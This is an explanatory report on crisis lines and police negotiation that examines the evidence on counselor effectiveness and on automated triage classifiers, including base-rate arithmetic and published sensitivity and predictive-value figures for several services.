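# Automated Systems in Crisis Lines, Suicide Intervention and Hostage Negotiation: What the Evidence Shows

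## How crisis lines and police negotiators work

Crisis lines answer people in distress by phone, text or online chat. The national line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centers. Crisis Text Line, a separate nonprofit, works mainly by text message. Trained counselors, some paid and some volunteer, answer the calls and messages. Police crisis negotiators do related work, talking with people who are holding hostages, have barricaded themselves in or are threatening suicide.

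Software now ranks people waiting for a crisis line, drafts replies for counselors, and simulates callers and suspects in training. People in crisis also turn directly to general-purpose chatbots, and millions of people already use them for mental health support, according to Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Demand on crisis lines is part of the reason. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, reports 23.3 million contacts with 988 since its launch in July 2022, including 4.2 million texts. It also cites a 2025 survey in which about three in four call centers reported staff shortages.

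### One text contact, from greeting to closure

People who text 988 first get an automated reply with a short menu of services. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes what happens next. The system generally puts the text in a shared portal, where any available counselor in the state matching the phone number's area code can take it. People move and keep their numbers, so the state may be wrong; routing by approximate location should begin by April 2027. If nobody answers within five minutes, the text goes to a national backup center, where counselors know less about local clinics and mobile crisis teams. Texts to the Spanish-language service have no such time limit, because the backup centers work only in English.

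Waits vary far more for texts than for calls. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly average wait ranged from 31 to 39 seconds for calls and from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts. Text conversations last longer, and some states do not staff their text service around the clock. Some people disconnect before anyone answers because they change their minds or the connection fails.

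Crisis lines also have to decide whom to answer first. Many services take messages in order of arrival, so an urgent message can wait behind less urgent ones (*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, 2023). Crisis Text Line uses a machine-learning program to order its queue instead. Crisis Text Line (2020) reported that texters who indicated a high risk of suicide reached a counselor within 25 seconds on average.

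The counselor's first task is to make a connection and find out whether the person is safe right now. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation. Its accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within roughly the first five to seven messages. The guide sets two questions, which are whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have taken any action to harm themselves today. Counselors may use their own words as long as they get the same information. The question about action comes early because a yes may mean that an attempt is under way, which takes priority over everything else.

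If a person says yes when asked about thoughts of suicide, the counselor goes on to assess desire, intent, capability and buffers. Mental Health Minnesota, a state nonprofit, lists what each covers. Desire includes hopelessness and feeling trapped or like a burden. Intent means a plan, preparations or a stated intention to die. Capability includes past attempts, intoxication and access to means. Buffers are things that protect against suicide, such as reasons for living or a friend close by. Crisis Text Line asks in order about thoughts, a plan, access to the means, and whether the person expects to act within 24 to 48 hours.

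Much of the conversation is listening. If the person is at risk, they and the counselor should also work out a safety plan together and ideally write it down. The plan lists warning signs that a crisis is building, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals to turn to, and steps to make the surroundings safer. The counselor can begin that last step during the conversation by asking the texter to put the means of suicide in another room. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a referral such as "call 988" is not in itself a safety plan.

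Most contacts end with a wrap-up, perhaps a referral to a local service, and an offer of follow-up. The text service that *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016) examined then asked texters whether they now felt better, the same or worse, and the counselor filled in a form. Researchers also use such answers and forms later to study conversations and build software.

In a few contacts, the counselor judges that the person is at imminent risk, meaning likely to attempt suicide very soon unless somebody acts, and the two cannot agree on a plan. A supervisor then steps in. Counseling Today (2021) reported that each Crisis Text Line supervisor watches three to 20 live conversations on a screen and has access to the texters' phone numbers. If the supervisor decides on emergency dispatch, they contact a local 911 center while the counselor keeps texting. 988 treats dispatch without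 consent as a last resort. Crisis Text Line put its dispatch rate at 0.82% of conversations, though other figures in the same account work out to about half that.

### A police negotiation

Negotiators also work by talking, but as part of a police operation. Although arrangements differ between forces, one officer, the primary negotiator, typically does all the speaking. A second listens in, keeps track of what the person has said and passes notes. Others interview relatives, log demands and deadlines, and brief the commander. The primary negotiator mostly listens, asks open questions, briefly reflects back what the person seems to feel, and tries to slow things down.

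Meanwhile a tactical unit holds the area and prepares to enter if someone inside is about to be hurt. The commander decides whether to send them in, based partly on the negotiator's reading of the person. So a misjudged remark or a misreading of the person's mood can endanger hostages and officers as well as the person on the line. The person may also never have asked to talk to anyone, whereas someone who texts a crisis line has usually started the conversation.

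### Where software can enter

Automated systems can be used at five points. Before any real contact, a program can simulate a caller or a suspect for staff to practice with. In the queue, it can rank the people waiting. During a conversation, it can work as a copilot, drafting replies that the counselor sends, changes or discards. It can also reply to the person directly, without a counselor. Lastly, it can escalate by monitoring a conversation and alerting a human. In police negotiation, the obvious uses are in training and in the notes that reach the primary negotiator.

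One of the two main kinds of program used for this work is the text classifier, which gives a piece of writing a label or a score, such as the probability that a conversation is high-risk. Developers train it on examples that people have labeled, adjusting its internal settings until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on examples it has not seen. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) treats this test as essential before any claim of prediction.

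A large language model is a far bigger network, with billions of adjustable settings, that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. It can therefore write a reply, summarize a conversation or play the part of a caller. It can also do a classifier's job if instructed to output a label.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model read the whole transcript after each conversation between a person and a mental health chatbot called Sona. The model raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. It also received notes from earlier conversations, but was instructed not to raise an alert based on those alone. A human clinician then assessed how serious the risk was.

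Low and colleagues studied which features of crisis conversations were associated with an emergency intervention. Interventions were more common when the conversation mentioned lethal means, the police, depressed mood or anxiety, and when the texter wrote more than the counselor. Because staff decide when to intervene, a classifier that uses interventions as its training labels learns to predict staff decisions, including any habits and mistakes behind them.

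### What an error costs

A crisis line may not get a chance to correct a program's mistake. If the program ranks someone too low in the queue, that person waits longer and may leave, and staff may never learn what happened to them.

False alarms do harm too. When a program wrongly moves someone to the front of a queue, others wait longer. A wrong dispatch sends police or an ambulance to someone who did not need them, and other people hear about it. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper from the nonprofit that administers 988, cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement. People with that fear have a reason to hide how bad things are, or not to write at all.

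How much an error matters therefore depends on whether a counselor reviews the program's output. A counselor who notices a poor draft loses a few seconds, but when a chatbot answers alone, no counselor is there to catch the error.

### Grading risk with the Columbia scale

Clinicians have a common instrument for grading risk, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Its short screening version has two to six plain questions, depending on the answers, and needs no mental health training to ask, according to Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*. Five of the questions climb in severity and, in the version described here, cover the past month:

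1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up
2. thoughts of killing oneself
3. thoughts about how
4. some intention of acting on the thoughts
5. a plan, worked out at least in part, with the intention of carrying it out

The sixth question is whether the person has done, started or prepared to do anything to end their life within the past three months. Someone who answers yes only to one or both of the first two questions is rated low risk. A yes to the third raises the rating to moderate, and a yes to the fourth, fifth or sixth raises it to high. Someone who reports no plan but has begun to prepare is therefore rated high risk. Each organization using the scale decides how to respond to each rating.

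In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) tested the scale by following 18,684 consecutive patients at a psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm through the national register of deaths. Thirteen died by suicide within a week. The best cutoff was the third question, and seven of the 13 had scored at or above it. The researchers concluded that the scale can help start a conversation about suicide and decide whom to assess more fully, but that a high score predicts suicide too weakly to justify admitting everyone who gets one. Trained staff interviewed these psychiatric patients, so the results may not apply to people texting a crisis line.

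It is also hard to give a conversation a single grade because the questions cover a period of weeks, while Saltz and Leibowicz write that people can move toward crisis and back toward stability within one conversation. A texter may start by complaining about school and disclose a plan 20 messages later. Another may start in acute danger and be much safer once a friend has arrived and the means are out of reach. A program that scores only the opening message will miss these changes. 988 Lifeline's rules account for them by requiring staff to try to reduce the risk first, even when a person seems about to act.

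Human counselors do not apply one fixed standard for imminent risk. 988 defines it using the phrase "very short time frame" but gives no number of hours. Drapeau cites figures from 2007 for four centers, whose rates of sending emergency services ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of calls. Differences between callers may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

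Four measures recur whenever someone tests a system that flags people at risk, and a worked example is the easiest way into them. Drapeau reports that 163 centers answered 557,567 calls between April and September 2021 and recorded 15,697 callers as being at imminent risk, or 2.8%. The figure is rough, since centers kept their records differently and some months are missing. Round it to 3%, and imagine a program that is right about 90% of the people at risk and 90% of everyone else. Over 10,000 contacts it would produce these counts:

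| | At imminent risk | Not at imminent risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 970 | 1,240 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 8,730 | 8,760 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all contacts that come from people at risk, here 300 of 10,000, or 3%. **Sensitivity** is the share of people at risk whom the program flags, here 270 of 300, or 90%. **Specificity** is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, here 8,730 of 9,700, also 90%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who are at risk, here 270 of 1,240, or about 22%. Nearly four in five flags are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

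The reason is the base rate. People not at risk outnumber the others by more than 30 to one, so even a small rate of error among them swamps the correct flags. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If specificity rises to 99%, false alarms drop from 970 to 97 and the positive predictive value rises to about 74%. That value falls sharply when the event is rarer. In Stockholm, 0.07% of patients died by suicide within a week, and Bjureberg and colleagues calculate that even a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 1.3% there. The real scale did worse, as seven of the 3,776 patients who scored at or above the cutoff died within the week, or about one in 540.

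Overall accuracy, the share of all contacts that a program gets right, does not show this. In the example above, a program that never flagged anybody would be right 97% of the time.

A low positive predictive value is tolerable for some purposes. Four false alarms for each real case may be acceptable if a counselor only reads flagged messages sooner, but that ratio would be indefensible if police were sent out for every flag.

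Nobody can directly observe who belongs in the "At imminent risk" column, so researchers use a proxy: a counselor's judgment, an emergency dispatch, or a death recorded in a register. Each proxy gives a different base rate, so two systems with the same published sensitivity may have been tested on identifying quite different groups of people.

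## How much human crisis lines help

Judging whether an automated system does as well as a human counselor requires knowing how well counselors do. Most callers and texters who give an opinion say that the contact helped them. It is much less certain whether crisis lines reduce deaths from suicide, and two studies published in 2026 had conflicting results.

### What changes during a call

In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and colleagues used silent monitoring to study 1,431 calls to the Hopeline Network, an American group of crisis lines. Researchers listened without taking part and scored how the caller and the counselor behaved. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports that callers' mood improved on average from the start to the end of the call, but many of the measures did not change significantly. Callers tended to improve more when the counselor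 was supportive and made good contact early on.

King and colleagues also had independent raters assess 100 taped calls to an Australian line for young people. Suicidal thoughts eased during the calls, and a much smaller share of callers seemed to be at imminent risk by the end. Still, 14% remained suicidal when the call finished.

These studies had no control group. People tend to call when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later without calling. A before-and-after comparison attributes all of that recovery to the counselor. Researchers could create a control group by leaving a random half of the calls unanswered, but no crisis line could justify doing so.

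To make random assignment acceptable, Gould and colleagues staggered a suicide intervention course called ASIST across centers in the national network and used the centers still waiting for it as the comparison. Silent monitors scored 1,507 calls between June 2008 and December 2009. The odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 1.74 times as high with an ASIST-trained counselor, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.39 to 2.18. Callers who spoke to trained counselors were also more likely to become less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful, but these differences were smaller.

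This trial is the best evidence that what a counselor does on a call affects how the caller feels by the end. But it compares one group of counselors with another, so it cannot measure how much calling helps compared with not calling.

Few other studies come close to that standard. Hoffberg and colleagues searched for work published from 1990 to May 2018 and found 33 studies with usable outcomes. They rated 80% at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. Three covered online chat and none covered texting. Many of the 33 studies excluded the callers at the highest risk, whom crisis lines most need to help.

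### What callers and texters say afterwards

*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) describes an earlier evaluation of the Lifeline's chat service that surveyed people before and after each chat. People were substantially less distressed at the end. Among suicidal chatters who answered, two-thirds said the chat had been helpful, but just under half said they were less suicidal.

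Phone callers gave higher ratings. Pew's *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) reports interviews with 437 adults who had used the Lifeline. About 98% said it had helped, and 88% said the call had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Two-thirds had worked out a plan with the counselor for handling such thoughts, and those callers were more likely to credit the call with preventing an attempt. The 88% figure depends on callers' own judgment of what they would otherwise have done, which nobody can check. It also leaves out anyone who died, could not be reached or did not want to be interviewed.

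*Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) analyzed surveys from 85,877 people who had used Crisis Text Line over one year, and linked each survey to the volunteer counselor's own report. With that many answers, chance has almost no effect on the averages, but a large sample does not correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't. Response to closing surveys on text lines is often low, and someone who gave up halfway through, or whose conversation ended with an ambulance arriving, may well be less inclined to answer. Suppose that one texter in five fills in the survey and 80% of those say the conversation helped. The share of all texters who were helped could then be anywhere from 16%, if the conversation helped none of the people who didn't answer, to 96%, if it helped all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow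 the range.

Callers whom researchers lose touch with can differ from those they reach. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* covers 2,000 callers to a Chinese hotline over 12 months. The researchers lost touch with 344 of them, who were more likely than the rest to have reported a high intent to die at the start of the call. Of the 1,656 they reached, 278 (16.8%) went on to a suicidal act within the year. Depending on what happened to the missing callers, the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 14% to 31%, even though the researchers reached more than four in five callers.

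The Chinese figures also show that a call does not end the danger for someone at high risk. They cannot show whether more of these young people would have harmed themselves without the call.

### Deaths after 988 began

Deaths are the most important outcome, and official registers record them without relying on survey responses. The launch of 988 in July 2022 let researchers compare deaths before and after that date. The line had existed since 2005 under a ten-digit number, so both of the 2026 studies are about the effects of a shorter number and a larger, better-funded service. Neither can show what would happen if the country had no crisis line.

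In a research letter published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena compared actual suicides after the launch of the 988 Lifeline with a forecast. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes their method and results. They used death records from January 1999 onward to model the trend and seasonal pattern before the launch, then projected it forward. The model predicted 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 from July 2022 to December 2024. There were 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11.0% (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

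The figure of 4,372 is the difference between the number of youth suicides forecast from the earlier trend and the number counted. Pew describes it as lives saved, but anything that changed for young people after mid-2022 could have contributed to it. The researchers did run several checks. The difference remained when they left the pandemic years out of the model. Cancer deaths, which a crisis line should not affect, showed no significant change. England, which had no similar launch, saw no similar fall in youth suicide.

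Among people aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, suicides were 4.5% below forecast. If 988 works, one would expect a smaller drop in a group that seldom calls. But any drop in that group suggests that the forecasts were somewhat high, or that something besides 988 was also reducing suicides.

The comparison between states raises a similar doubt. In the ten states where answered calls grew most, monthly calls rose by 146% and youth suicides were 18.2% below forecast. In the ten where calls grew least, calls rose by 24% and suicides were still 10.6% below forecast. If the effect is proportional to call growth, suicides in a state with no growth would still have been about 9% below forecast. That is a crude extrapolation from two groups of states, but it implies that most of the national drop had little to do with extra calls. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse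 University who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states where 988 caught on may also invest more in suicide prevention generally.

Before 988 launched in July 2022, some states answered nearly all of their own calls, while others left many to be answered elsewhere. The new federal money could improve in-state answering more in the second group. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, therefore tests whether suicide changed more in that group after the launch, a method known as difference-in-differences.

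The service improved more in the states with large gaps, which answered more calls themselves. This did not detectably reduce suicide deaths, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest reductions in the short run. Wider measures of mental health did not improve significantly either.

Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. Hansen and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which cancels out any change that was equal in every state. The short number and the national publicity reached everyone, so this method would miss any deaths they prevented equally across the country. A drop of 4,372 deaths over two and a half years would also be much harder to detect in figures for all ages than in figures for the young. According to GAO, more than 49,000 Americans of all ages died by suicide in 2023, and at that rate the drop would lower the total by only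 about 3.5%.

The results for individual states are harder to reconcile. Patel and colleagues found a larger fall where answered calls grew more, while Hansen and colleagues found no extra fall where the service had improved most. Hansen and colleagues have the stronger design because they sorted states by a gap that existed before the launch, whereas growth in calls after the launch depends partly on what else a state was doing about suicide. Youth suicide probably did fall below its earlier trend, and answering more calls in-state probably explains little of the fall.

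Counselors may still prevent deaths among the people they talk to. Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. If a fifth of the people who would otherwise die by suicide contacted the line, and it prevented a quarter of their deaths, total suicides would fall by just 5%, even though that would be a remarkable success for a conversation. An expansion that reached only some of those people would have a smaller effect. For the same reason, the developer of an automated system would need either an enormous number of users or a very large effect to show a change in deaths.

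### Who gets an answer

Demand for 988 has grown faster than many centers can hire. Between July 2022 and September 2025, monthly calls rose by 87% and monthly texts by 260%, according to GAO. The share of calls that a counselor answered also rose, from about 83% to about 90%. At that rate, roughly 46,000 of the 460,264 calls in September 2025 ended before a counselor answered. Monthly answer rates ranged from 82% to nearly 100% for texts and from 70% to 99% for chats.

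Performance varies far more between states than the national figures suggest. GAO's numbers for local centers in September 2025 cover only the states that offered each service:

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median state's answer rate | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| Lowest and highest state | 57% to 100% | 6% to 95% | 6% to 95% |
| Median state's average wait | 22 seconds | 28 seconds | 28.5 seconds |
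| Shortest and longest average wait | 1 to 59 seconds | 8 seconds to over 5 minutes | 8 seconds to over 13 minutes |

National backup centers pick up texts that local staff miss, so a 6% answer rate does not mean that 94% of texters got no reply. In-state answer rates for calls have kept improving. According to KFF, 26 states answered at least 90% of their calls in-state in May 2026, up from eight before the launch.

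Staffing is the main constraint. In a national survey published in JAMA Network Open and reported in AJMC's *Can the 988 Crisis Lifeline Keep Up With Demand* (2026), 159 of 206 centers responded, and only 29% of them described themselves as fully staffed. The other 71% ranged from centers short of one counselor to centers short of dozens. About 87% had difficulty staffing for the number of contacts they received, 89% had trouble finding the money to hire, and about 80% struggled to recruit or keep people. The average center had 34 counselors, with nine on a typical shift, but centers ranged from one counselor to 309.

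State officials made similar complaints to GAO, citing stressful work, uncompetitive pay and round-the-clock hours. Some counselors also handle several text conversations at once, which shortens the queue but divides their attention.

These shortages complicate any comparison between crisis lines and software, because for some people the alternative to a program is a long wait. Others may not think of calling at all. Scientific American reports that when Ueda-Ballmer surveyed adults under 50 about where they might seek mental health support, far more named generative AI than 988.

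### Which human?

The monitors who listened to Hopeline calls in 2003 and 2004 heard some very poor counseling. Counselors did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts. In 15.6% of calls they fell below the researchers' minimum standard, for instance by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls the counselor told the caller to go ahead with suicide. Twice the researchers had to start an emergency rescue for a caller at imminent risk because the counselor had not. Results also differed significantly between centers.

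Ten years later Ramchand and colleagues monitored 241 calls to ten accredited hotlines in California. In Hoffberg and colleagues' summary, callers' distress decreased at an average rate of 43%, with centers ranging from 28% to 64%. One center put callers on hold in 26% of calls, while some others put nobody on hold. Counselors at centers in the national Lifeline network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at the other centers. The Lifeline centers may have had better training, stricter rules, or more calls in which the question came up naturally.

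Training is one plausible source of such differences, given the results of the ASIST trial. Centers can hire counselors without any educational prerequisites, so for many, on-the-job training is their only preparation. Some counselors in *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024) thought their training was inadequate, but the survey had close to 50 participants, too few to show how common that view is.

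Text conversations vary in quality too. UBC Okanagan's *texts can help when someone is dealing with a mental health crisis* (2022) describes research in which good experiences were much more common than bad ones, though some users found the replies clichéd, overly scripted or invalidating. Many of the 39 young adults interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* liked the privacy and the chance to edit what they wrote, but some were dissatisfied with how general the conversations could be.

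In *The most effective interventions for classification model development to predict chat outcomes* (2024), Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues looked for the particular messages that make a difference. They used chats from 6,903 people who had rated their hopelessness, sense of entrapment and will to live before and after contacting the Dutch suicide prevention line. They trained a model to predict the later ratings from the text, then examined which counselor messages most affected its predictions. Affirming messages and signs of personal involvement were associated with better ratings, and macros (ready-made replies that a counselor can insert) with worse ones.

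The link between macros and worse ratings should worry anyone who builds software to draft replies, but it is only a correlation. Counselors may use macros when a chat is already going badly. Chats that ended early because the person was somewhere unsafe also got worse ratings, and the danger itself is an obvious explanation for that.

Anyone who claims that a program is "as good as a human" has to say which humans. A program that asked 60% of callers about suicidal thoughts would ask more often than the Hopeline counselors did in 2003 and 2004, and more often than the California centers outside the Lifeline network did in 2014. It would ask less often than the Lifeline centers in the same California study, and it would break 988's current rule of asking every time.

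## Algorithms that decide who is answered first

A program that ranks a crisis line's queue changes who waits but does not add counseling time. Whether this helps depends on what share of the people at risk the program identifies, how many others it moves ahead with them, and how short-staffed the line is at the time.

### Crisis Text Line's triage, step by step

Crisis Text Line has ranked texters by urgency since it opened in 2013. The order of replies matters most at night, because the largest influx of texters at imminent risk comes between midnight and 4 a.m., according to the service's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017). The service classifies texters as at imminent risk only if they have a plan for suicide, have the means to carry it out, and expect to act within 24 hours.

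Crisis Text Line's original program searched a texter's opening messages for 50 words, such as "die" and "suicide", that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. If it found one, it highlighted the conversation in orange and moved it to the top of the queue. Staff called this a "code orange". The program wrongly flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed", and it missed people who described an attempt in progress without using any of the words. The Social Science Research Council describes keyword scanning as a built-in feature of helpline platforms.

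By 2017 the service had replaced the list with a program trained on its own past conversations. It worked roughly like this:

1. A texter sends a few messages describing the crisis and joins the queue.
2. The program breaks those messages into words and short phrases.
3. It checks whether each word or phrase is more closely associated with high-risk conversations or with the rest.
4. If the evidence points to high risk, it marks the texter code orange and moves them to the top.
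5. After the conversation, the counselor records the level of risk in a survey, and developers use those answers as labels for training.

The association in step 3 is a standard quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(phrase and high risk) ÷ (P(phrase) × P(high risk))]

Suppose that 3% of all conversations are high-risk. If 30% of those containing a certain phrase are high-risk, the ratio in the brackets is 10 and the PMI is positive, so the phrase counts toward a flag. If only 1% are, the PMI is negative and the phrase counts against a flag. This can happen with a phrase about losing a friend to suicide, even though it contains the word "suicide". Crisis Text Line gives messages from bereaved texters as examples of false alarms that the new program avoided.

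### What the published figures leave out

Crisis Text Line tested the 2017 program on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported an accuracy of 90.2%. The program produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate.

The accuracy figure is almost useless for judging how many people at risk the program found. At a base rate of 3%, 45,000 conversations would include 1,350 texters at imminent risk, and an accuracy of 90.2% would mean about 4,400 errors. With that many errors, the program could have missed all 1,350 of those texters or none of them. A program that never flagged anybody, as in the earlier example, would have a higher accuracy of 97%.

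The comparisons with the word list are more useful, but they don't include the word list's own miss rate, so a 13% lower miss rate could mean a fall from 40% to 35%, or from 10% to just under 9%.

A later post, Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, describes a replacement built from several neural networks. The replacement identified 86% of people at "severe imminent risk", and the service expected to answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. The 86% is a sensitivity, which is a relevant measure, but the post doesn't report the false alarm rate, which is also needed because a program can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everyone.

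It is also unclear which texters the 86% figure describes. The networks were trained on conversations that counselors had tagged "Suicide", a label that covers many more texters than those about to make an attempt. In an interview with Caring Magazine, the service said it could identify over 80% of texters experiencing suicidal ideation from their first three messages. Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* uses the term "imminent risk" again, with the same 86% figure.

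These groups differ greatly in size. Suicide came up in more than a quarter of the 1.5 million conversations the service supported in 2025, according to Crisis Text Line's *24/7 Free Confidential Mental Health Support*. Yet *Interconnected Issue #1* reports that fewer than 1% of the service's conversations with texters who express suicidal thoughts require emergency services.

The best evidence that the triage worked is a drop in waiting times. After the service introduced a machine-learning model, the median wait for high-risk texters fell from eight minutes to three, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. The quarter who waited longest had waited at least 35 minutes before the change and at least 11 minutes after it. This is a before-and-after comparison, so extra volunteers or quieter nights could explain part of the drop.

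Crisis Text Line still says in its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that "automated processes" may help set the order in which texters reach a counselor, based on the urgency of their crisis. The policy doesn't describe the program or give error rates, and the older figures may not apply to this program. The 86% figure was already old when the service repeated it during a dispute over sharing data with a company called Loris, an arrangement it ended in January 2022. By then the service had over 200 million messages to learn from, up from 65 million when it first published the figure.

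One of its newer models predicts when a texter might disengage, so a supervisor can step in. That could help with a weakness of the earlier networks, which used only the opening messages.

### How other services' classifiers compare

Researchers working with other services have published more about their programs' errors. Xu and colleagues (2021) combined a language model with a list of risk-related terms for an online counseling site. Swaminathan and colleagues, in the article that gives Crisis Text Line's waiting times, report that this system had a recall (sensitivity) of 0.870 and a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.649 for crisis cases. For other cases, recall was 0.942 and precision was 0.984. Calculated from these figures, about 11% of the cases were crises. If only 3% were crises and recall stayed the same for both groups, precision for crisis cases would fall from 65% to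 about 32%.

More recent classifiers also have a lower positive predictive value when fewer messages are about suicide. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 96.7%, a specificity of 97.8% and a positive predictive value of 87.5% for suicide-related messages. Roughly one message in seven in its test set was about suicide. If only 3% were, the positive predictive value would be about 58%.

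SafeUT is a crisis texting app staffed mostly by clinical social workers. Researchers trained a neural network on 5,992 of its conversations with people in Utah, Idaho and Nevada, using the counselors' risk ratings as labels. The network identified 62% of the conversations that counselors had rated moderate risk or higher, compared with 40% for a simpler model based on word frequencies. It wrongly flagged 7% of those rated lower.

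A team of four then reread the conversations that the network had apparently misclassified. They agreed with the network's label rather than the counselor's on 15 of 32 misses and about 20 of 33 false alarms, so more than half of the apparent errors were at least debatable. The team did not reread the conversations where the two labels matched, and some of those labels may also have been wrong.

Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, used 17,654 chats from Sahar, an Israeli online crisis service. They built a lexicon of phrases that express known risk factors, such as hopelessness and not belonging, and used it to give a language model extra training. The model found 78.3% of the chats in which volunteers had noted suicidal thoughts, and 68.9% of its flags were correct. Without the lexicon, it found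 72.9% of those chats.

A crisis line also needs to distinguish the few people who are about to act on suicidal thoughts from the many others waiting who have such thoughts. Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, attempted this with chats from the same service. They compared 312 chats at imminent risk with 2,997 in which the person had suicidal thoughts but no urgent intent. Their model found 49.2% of the imminent cases, and 46.7% of the chats it flagged were at imminent risk. It was a simple model that counted phrases from a lexicon, so a stronger one might do better. The researchers advise caution in interpreting its results.

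*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that it was feasible for models to sort transcripts of Arabic calls into two risk categories, but that they identified lower-severity suicidal thoughts less reliably than high risk.

Most of these results are hard to apply to a queue, because a program ranking people who are still waiting has only their opening messages. The SafeUT network used whole conversations, including the counselor's messages, and the Sahar models also worked from chats with a volunteer. By the end of such a chat, the counselor or volunteer may have asked directly about suicide and received an answer.

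### A crisis detector in daily use

The fullest account of a program in daily use comes from Cerebral, an American telehealth company. Swaminathan and colleagues describe its program, which checks the chat messages patients send every ten minutes. A filter keeps only messages that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crises. A statistical model then scores those messages, and the program posts the likely crises to a staff channel. Crisis specialists read each one and mark whether it was flagged appropriately.

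The developers had to decide how many false alarms they would accept to detect one more crisis. They surveyed six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, and settled on 20. If missing a crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag any message with more than a one in 21 chance (about 5%) of being a crisis. The program used a lower threshold, flagging any message it scored above 1%.

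In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, about 0.5% of which were crisis messages. The model flagged 97.5% of the crisis messages that the filter let through, and 66% of its flags were correct. The article gives two counts of the crisis messages that the filter discarded, four and 28. If 28 is right, the filter and model together caught about 93% of all crisis messages.

A positive predictive value of 66% is remarkably high for such a low base rate, largely because patients also use the chat for matters such as rescheduling appointments and asking about medication, and a program can easily tell those messages from a crisis. The same approach did far worse on an earlier test set, in which many of the non-crisis messages came from patients in the week before a crisis. The model wrongly flagged 88% of all the non-crisis messages in that set. Most people who write to a crisis line are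 distressed, so its queue probably resembles the earlier set more than it resembles Cerebral's ordinary messages.

Before Cerebral introduced the program, staff took more than nine hours on average to respond to chat messages. In October 2022, a specialist reviewed the typical crisis message within 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. There was no control group, but the difference is so large that the program very likely caused most of it. The October times run only until a specialist reviewed the message, not until the patient got help.

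Each of these programs was looking for something different:

| Service | What the label records | Share with the label | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online counseling site (Xu and colleagues) | Crisis case | About 11% | 87% | 65% |
| SafeUT | Counselor's rating of moderate risk or higher | 15% | 62% | About 60% |
| Sahar (Grimland and colleagues) | Volunteer's note of suicidal thoughts | 17% | 78% | 69% |
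| Sahar (Levi-Belz and colleagues) | Decision to involve police or child protection | 9% | 49% | 47% |
| Cerebral (Swaminathan and colleagues) | Specialist's view that a message needed attention | 0.5% | 93% to 97.5% | 66% |

The 11% for the counseling site and the 60% for SafeUT are calculations from other published figures.

### Labels are judgments

The labels from SafeUT, Sahar and Cerebral record what a counselor, volunteer or specialist thought, not whether the person later attempted suicide.

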